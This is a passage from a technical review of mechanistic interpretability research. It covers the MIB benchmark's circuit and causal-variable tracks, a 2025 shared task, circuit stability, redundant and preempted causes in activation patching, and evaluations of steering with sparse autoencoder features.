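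Neuron circuits did poorly partly because of how MIB measures size. Keeping a neuron counts as keeping its share of all the edges that leave its component, so these circuits can't be as sparse as edge circuits. The result therefore doesn't contradict the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found for agreement. Arora and colleagues later found that relevance patching, their preferred attribution method, had the best CMD for MIB's edge circuits on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

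The track does not test feature circuits. MIB treats finding good units and finding the connections between them as separate problems, though Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that each affects the other. MIB can check completeness automatically only on InterpBench, whose true circuit is known. A good score shows only where a circuit is, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks like MIB do not test explanations of what a circuit's parts do.

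### Swapping one variable

The second track tests whether a method can find a single causal variable inside a hidden vector. For example, adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, because 7 + 5 = 12, while adding 30 + 47 requires no carry. If a model stores the carry separately, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. This swap is called an interchange intervention. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs for which the model and the hypothesised algorithm give the same answer after the same swap.

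Distributed alignment search (DAS), the alignment search in Mueller's survey, learns which part of the vector to swap. If $h_b$ is the hidden vector on the original input and $h_c$ the vector on the counterfactual input, DAS replaces $h_b$ with

$$h' = h_b + PP^\top(h_c - h_b)$$

The columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Only the part of the vector along these directions changes. Training adjusts $P$, but not the model, to make the output match the algorithm's answer as often as possible.

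The other methods that MIB compares with DAS use fixed units. One learns a mask that selects which neurons to swap, and another learns a mask over features from publicly available SAEs. Both masks are trained on the algorithm's answers, so they are supervised, as DAS is, but only DAS can learn new directions. The simplest baseline swaps the full vector.

For the multiple-choice tasks, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, labelled D, and in the counterfactual it is the third option, labelled F. Swapping in the counterfactual position should produce C, the third letter in the original question, while swapping in the counterfactual letter should produce F.

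The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Variable and model | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position (MCQA), Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position (ARC Easy), Llama 3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city (RAVEL), Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
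| Country of a city (RAVEL), Llama 3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry, Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS usually came first, and SAE features were generally no better than neurons. On the project's web page, Mueller and colleagues name one exception, the continent variable in Gemma-2, where SAE features lead by one point at the best layer but trail by two on average. The researchers also describe SAE results as erratic, ranging from close to the best method to close to the worst.

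This result counts against using SAE features to isolate a known concept, as do results from the steering benchmark AxBench. It is weaker evidence about their main use in feature circuits, which is to suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for. MIB can't test that use because every variable in it comes from a hypothesis.

No method found a clear carry variable. Muratore and Mathis (2026) found in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that swapping a random part of the vector scores 26%, so the Gemma-2 results are close to a random baseline. Results are somewhat better for Llama 3.1, perhaps because it encodes a number such as 17 as a single token. The models may store the carry in a form that linear methods miss, or they may have no such variable. Mueller and colleagues cite *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, an earlier paper that Mueller and three of the others co-wrote. It concluded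 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which would fit the second explanation.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, turned MIB into a public competition in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which Mueller co-wrote.

One successful way to find circuits was to combine methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores from three attribution methods and a learned mask. Across three combinations of model and task, this raised the average CPR on the private test set from the baseline's 1.59 to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. So the new circuits favoured the right answer more strongly but did not behave more like the full model.

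A second team, led by Yaniv Nikankin and including two of the organisers, noticed that an edge can help on some examples and hurt on others. They resampled the training data and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. For IOI in Llama 3.1, CPR rose from 2.08 to 2.39. But on MCQA in the same model, CMD was worse than the baseline (0.45 against 0.14). A third team scored whole paths through the network and did well on IOI in GPT-2 (CMD 0.02) but badly in Qwen-2.5 (0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that no entry clearly won.

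The only team in the variable track added nonlinear functions to DAS. On RAVEL in Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. Accuracy did not improve for the carry variable, where the nonlinear version scored 53% and ordinary DAS scored 54%.

However, a nonlinear method could score perfectly without revealing anything about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any neural network with any algorithm. MIB accepts any invertible map, so its rules don't exclude this. Arad and colleagues recognise the problem and ask for more checks that a method has found a variable in the model and not learned it during training. The simpler of the two nonlinear versions did about as well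 as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring. The usual safeguard is to restrict the map to linear functions, as DAS does, but this assumes that models store concepts linearly.

### Would new data give the same circuit?

MIB scores circuits on their behavior, so two methods can both score well even if their circuits share few edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much circuits vary by resampling the examples 100 times and running attribution methods on each sample. It used GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. On average, two circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.56, meaning that 56% of the edges in at least one of the two circuits were in both. Changing the attribution method or its settings could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to less than 0.1.

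With exact patching in GPT-2, an edge's effect typically varied across inputs by about half its average size. With the gradient approximation, the variation was often larger than the average effect. The paper recommends reporting stability alongside faithfulness and tentatively suggests an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

These figures may overstate the problem for MIB. In the comparison of settings, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of inputs, so they were poor circuits. MIB's scores come mostly from much larger ones. The overlap measure also counts every edge equally, so overlap could be low even if a core group of edges stayed the same. A low CMD is evidence that a method finds circuits that reproduce the full model's behavior, but a claim about any particular edge still needs a separate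 test on new data.

### How much does DAS's lead prove?

Mueller and colleagues find it unsurprising that DAS wins, because it is the only method that learns its features from the hypothesised algorithm. They treat its score as a target for unsupervised methods. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) presents an unsupervised method that groups activations by their local geometry. It beat the unsupervised baselines on MCQA and RAVEL and was often competitive with the supervised ones.

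DAS does not seem to need all of its supervision. Muratore and Mathis replaced the full algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and took the target answers from the model itself. Given the same amount of data and training, their method matched DAS. In one test on Gemma-2, shuffling the carefully matched input pairs lowered the score by at most 1.3 percentage points.

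Muratore and Mathis also found a weakness in scoring against correct answers. MIB leaves out examples that the model gets wrong, but they included these examples in a test on ARC. When the model had answered the counterfactual question wrongly, a swap trained on the model's own probabilities carried over that wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a swap trained on correct answers. But the swap trained on correct answers did slightly better on MIB's own score, 71.5% to 70.0%. The benchmark can therefore slightly favour a method that is better at producing correct answers, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less accurately.

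A harder problem is that DAS can produce effects larger than those of the network's own computation. For example, if copying the full vector raises the log-odds of the new answer by 2, one part of the vector might add 5 while the rest subtracts 3. Training that favours a larger effect will pick out the part that adds 5, even if that part doesn't represent the concept more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found this pattern across many models. On a film-review task in Qwen-2.5, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of copying the full vector, most of the excess disappeared.

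MIB mostly counts correct answers, so when the full vector already gives the right answer, it misses cases where DAS has a larger effect than the full vector. In other cases, the larger effect can raise accuracy. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 16,489 places inside their networks where DAS had a significantly larger effect than the full vector, and at about half of them its accuracy was also significantly higher. Some of DAS's lead over the full vector may therefore come from its training. This explanation works less well for answer position and the carry, where the full vector also transfers other variables and should do badly anyway. The masks for neurons and SAE features are also trained to maximise the score, so DAS may beat them partly because it can choose from more directions.

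### The benchmark in 2026

MIB has become a common reference point for new methods, but it has not settled how the field should evaluate them. In November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues described the field's standards as still evolving and proposed another evaluation framework in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The arithmetic results also call for some caution, since Muratore and Mathis note that versions of the MIB paper give different figures for the carry variable and that the official leaderboard has no arithmetic entry.

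MIB's models are now small and old. Llama 3.1 and Gemma-2 date from 2024 and GPT-2 from 2019, and Muratore and Mathis still used them in late 2026. Mueller and colleagues accept that any selection will be incomplete and call MIB a "living benchmark" that others can extend. Small models also make it possible to compare methods that need little compute with methods that need a lot, since exact edge patching was already impractical on Gemma-2. But the rankings may not hold for current systems. In the resampling experiments, circuits were less stable in the billion-parameter Llama models than in GPT-2 Small.

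## What is missed by testing one component or one concept at a time?

Most of the methods described so far score a component by changing it alone or by estimating the effect of doing so. In his single-author paper *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that this misses some causes in predictable ways. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence: an effect depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. Activation patching tests for this kind of dependence. Philosophers have long known of cases where such a test gives the wrong answer, and Mueller expects many of these cases in neural networks.

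### Redundant causes

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. By this test, neither throw caused the break.

Two components of a network with activations $a$ and $b$ can behave in the same way. Suppose that the output is

$$y = \min(1,\ a + b)$$

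and that $a = b = 1$, so $y = 1$. Setting $a$ to zero gives $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, an indirect effect of zero, and the result for $b$ is the same. Setting both to zero lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. A search that ablates one component at a time would discard both, although together they produce the whole output. Real networks seldom have such a sharp ceiling, but any response that levels off creates a milder version of the problem, in which each component's effect is too small to pass the threshold for a circuit.

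In a second version, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Philosophers call this preemption. It also occurs in language models, where some attention heads perform a function only when researchers disable the heads that normally perform it. Mueller expects ablation to find the main component and miss the backup. If the backup compensates fully, ablation misses the main component too.

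Testing every combination would solve the problem, but GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads alone have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Mueller suggests building up sets greedily and injecting activations where a component is normally inactive. In the example above, when $a = b = 0$, setting $a$ to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, which reveals a cause that ablation missed. He also recommends developing methods on toy networks with built-in redundancy.

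Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundancy, the first version of the bottle case, in a large language model. When several components push in the same direction, their effects often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

### Effects that stop partway along a chain

The other problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Let $r = 1$ if the boulder rolls and $d = 1$ if the hiker ducks, which happens exactly when the boulder rolls. Survival is

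$$s = 1 - r(1 - d)$$

If the boulder rolls, the hiker ducks and survives ($r = d = 1$, $s = 1$). If it doesn't roll, the hiker doesn't duck and still survives ($r = d = 0$, $s = 1$). But if the boulder rolls and the hiker stays upright, the hiker dies ($s = 0$). Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, so the dependence is not transitive.

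Transitivity is guaranteed if the first cause can set the middle one to every value the middle one can take, and every path to the effect runs through the middle one. Single neurons, heads and SAE features are unlikely to meet these strict conditions, because many other components influence each of them and the network has many routes around them. A layer's full hidden vector can be a bottleneck that every path runs through, but it is hard to interpret. An edge in a circuit is therefore best treated as a claim about only the two components it connects.

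If researchers keep only the components that measurably change the output, they lose the steps by which the model builds its intermediate concepts, but if they keep everything that affects anything downstream, the circuit becomes too large to read.

Mueller illustrates this with the numbered-list circuit from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The circuit contained a feature for counting upward, in a layer-3 attention output of Pythia-70M, but the feature had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show how the model computed it. He reran the same method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the next-word prediction, and found a chain of earlier features. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, those in layer 1 detect sequences of numbers in any order, and those in layer 2 detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts from features for all commas and narrows to commas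 inside lists of numbers. The counting feature turned out to respond mainly to numbers, although the original analysis had described it as covering ordered lists in general.

The new circuit also contained features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts in the sample rather than how the model counts. Mueller labelled the features by hand and calls the case an anecdote. It is also unclear whether the early features have no effect on the final prediction or an effect too small to pass the threshold.

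Mueller suggests that components that directly affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning a model. To predict how the model will generalise, he advises keeping some of the local steps and using varied data to remove steps that matter only for a few inputs.

Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. He replies that models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case the search would be especially likely to miss the components behind those behaviours. The second is that these puzzles involve events that either happen or don't, while effects in a network come in degrees. But graded effects can also fade along a chain. One neuron can strongly influence a second, and the second the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. Researchers also turn graded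 effects back into a yes or no when they use a threshold to decide what belongs in a circuit.

Mueller does not recommend giving up counterfactual tests. Many rival theories of causation were designed for settings such as medicine, where counterfactuals are hard to observe, but in a neural network researchers can set any activation to any value.

### Measuring the interactions

Two years later, Mueller co-wrote a paper that puts numbers on the problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare the usual way of patching a component with its reverse, which runs the model on the counterfactual input and restores the component's original value. The two effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model:

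$$\text{usual effect} = \text{restoring effect} + \text{interaction}$$

If $y = \min(1, a + b)$ and both activations are 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, the usual effect of $a$ is 0 and its restoring effect is 1, so the interaction is −1. If $y = ab$, the output needs both components, so the usual effect is 1, the restoring effect is 0 and the interaction is +1.

They measured these terms in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task that MIB also uses. The output measure is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. One of the heads that copy the right name to the output has a restoring effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which leaves a usual effect of 0.294. It ranks first among the 144 heads by restoring effect and twelfth by the usual one. Four backup heads fall from ranks 4–12 by restoring effect to 15–128 by the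 usual one.

Ranking heads by restoring effect creates the opposite error. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by the usual effect, but eight of them fall out of the top 26 by restoring effect, because their output is useful only when other heads are active.

Scores for single heads also don't predict the effect of replacing a group of heads. Replacing the activations of all 144 heads lowered the gap by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other heads help the model while the circuit is intact, but push it toward the wrong name once the circuit's activations are replaced.

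The size of the problem depends on the counterfactual. For subject-verb agreement, where the two inputs differ by one word, the two rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. For the name task with new names throughout, the correlation is 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it falls to 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interactions as a warning sign instead of trying to remove them. But a negative interaction doesn't identify which components are redundant with each other. Three of the four backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were disabled. They still describe simultaneous redundancy as likely, so Mueller's concession from 2024 still applies.

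Vaidyanathan then worked with other co-authors, without Mueller, to build the missing interactions into the search. The method in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) holds later components at their original values during an intervention so that they cannot compensate. With ordinary patching, the backup heads in GPT-2 had a larger effect as a group (0.74) than the main name-copying heads (0.14). After averaging over different choices of which components to hold fixed, the main heads had the larger effect (1.16, against 0.60 for the backup heads).

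The search method JuntaLearner scores sets of attention heads and gradually shrinks them. One measure of its success is how much damage removing a small circuit does. Averaged across fifteen combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 on this measure with one configuration per model, while exact patching of single heads scored 0.64. The average gain in accuracy is therefore small. Holding later heads fixed lowered all the scores on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. The clearer benefit is speed on large models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

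### Features that detect and features that control

Steering with SAE features takes a similar shortcut. A researcher finds a feature that is active on texts about a concept, then increases its activation and expects the model to write about that concept. Early results were poor. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma-2. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero.

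SAE features averaged a steering score of 0.165. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, scored 0.615. Even DiffMean, which adds the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept, scored 0.239. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' low scores to their automatically written labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. When they instead chose the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is chance), but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

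Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by separating two roles. Input features detect patterns in the text, while output features change which words the model produces. For each feature, they first use the logit lens to turn its direction into a list $L$ of the 20 words it most promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature, $T$, that are also on the list:

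$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score comes from an intervention. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly. If the highest-ranked word from $L$ then has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ words, the score is the rise, compared with the model without steering, in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

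For a word near the top of the ranking, $P$ is practically its probability.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up to the right strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In general, input features dominate the first half of the model and output features dominate the last third. Few features score high on both, and those that do tend to produce associated words. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses".

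Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, keeping only features with a high output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
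| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing it with the original AxBench figures. Their own rerun scored higher than those figures even before selection, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. Compared with that rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. Selection also drops any concept whose feature fails the test, so the last row covers fewer concepts than the rows for the other methods. SAE steering is therefore better than AxBench suggested, but still far behind prompting.

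Later work disputes how much of the gain depends on an output test. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and got close to LoRA's score on several forums. Their method included the output score, but removing it made only a modest difference. Good labels may therefore produce much of the same gain, at least for the common topics they tested.

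Choosing a single best feature may be a mistake, because SAEs often split one concept across several similar features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, add the close neighbours of the top-ranked features. The gains were mostly small. When the task was to make text less toxic, the largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama 2, while one method in Gemma-2 went from 73.77% to 73.79%. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also uses the geometry of features, to predict how far a feature must be turned up before the model starts refusing requests. A feature with many close neighbours has to be turned up much less.

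The output score also relies on one neutral prompt, and a feature may act differently on others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's word scores. Few features had a consistent effect. Features tied to facts, such as a city's country, usually changed the scores along several directions. Features involved in copying or rule-following had scattered effects, since the right output depends on what the model is copying. The researchers removed features rather than turning them up, but their results suggest testing a steering feature on more than one prompt.

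### Steering one concept and moving others

Tests like AxBench check whether the intended concept appears in the text, but not what else changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to measure this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. A grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). By repeating some sentences, they could make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

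The features looked well separated when judged by correlation. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. This suggested that steering might sometimes be too weak but should have few side effects.

To check, they took the feature most correlated with each value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A classifier on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every value changed. If $\Delta_{i \to j}$ is the change in value $j$ when steering the feature for value $i$, selectivity is

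$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i \to i}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{i \to j}|}$$

The sum in the denominator covers only values of the other concepts, so the score can exceed 1. Suppose that steering "science" raises the log-odds of "science" by 2.0 and changes those of positive sentiment by 1.5, past tense by −1.5 and passive voice by 1.0, with no other side effects. Selectivity is 2.0/(1.5 + 1.5 + 1.0) = 0.5, so the side effects total twice the intended effect.

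The table gives average selectivity, with the best feature in parentheses. Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of features active, and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the differences between paired inputs.

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
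| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A score of 0.29 means the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values, so the average side effect is less than half as large as the intended effect. Steering therefore changes its target but usually changes other values too. Stronger correlations in the training data did not consistently make the side effects worse.

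These features hardly interact, unlike the attention heads in GPT-2's name circuit, so interference between them is unlikely to be the explanation. Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match.

Additive effects can still be unselective. Suppose that the science feature adds 2 to the log-odds of science and 1 to those of positive sentiment, while the sentiment feature adds 0.5 and 2. Steering both adds 2.5 and 3, exactly the sums of their separate effects, yet each feature changes both concepts. Additivity means only that one feature's effects do not depend on the other's, however many concepts each affects. It does make side effects predictable, so one could in principle cancel the science feature's effect on sentiment by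 steering the sentiment feature down by half as much, if additivity also holds in that direction.

To show that two mechanisms are separate, researchers have to intervene and measure the effects on other behaviours. Showing that two circuits share no parts or that two features do not interact isn't enough. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Position* that making a model refuse requests by intervening on a layer does not show that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompts.

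The choice of features may explain part of the poor selectivity. The main experiment steered the features most correlated with each concept, but these may be what Arad and colleagues call input features, which are poor at controlling the output. The steering strength was also well above any value the features reached in training, and stronger steering may have more side effects. Sentences generated from a grammar vary much less than ordinary text, and all four concepts have a few fixed values, unlike a quality such as politeness, which varies by degrees. Mueller and colleagues present the study as a way to find out when and why steering fails, and leave it to larger benchmarks to measure how often it fails in practice.
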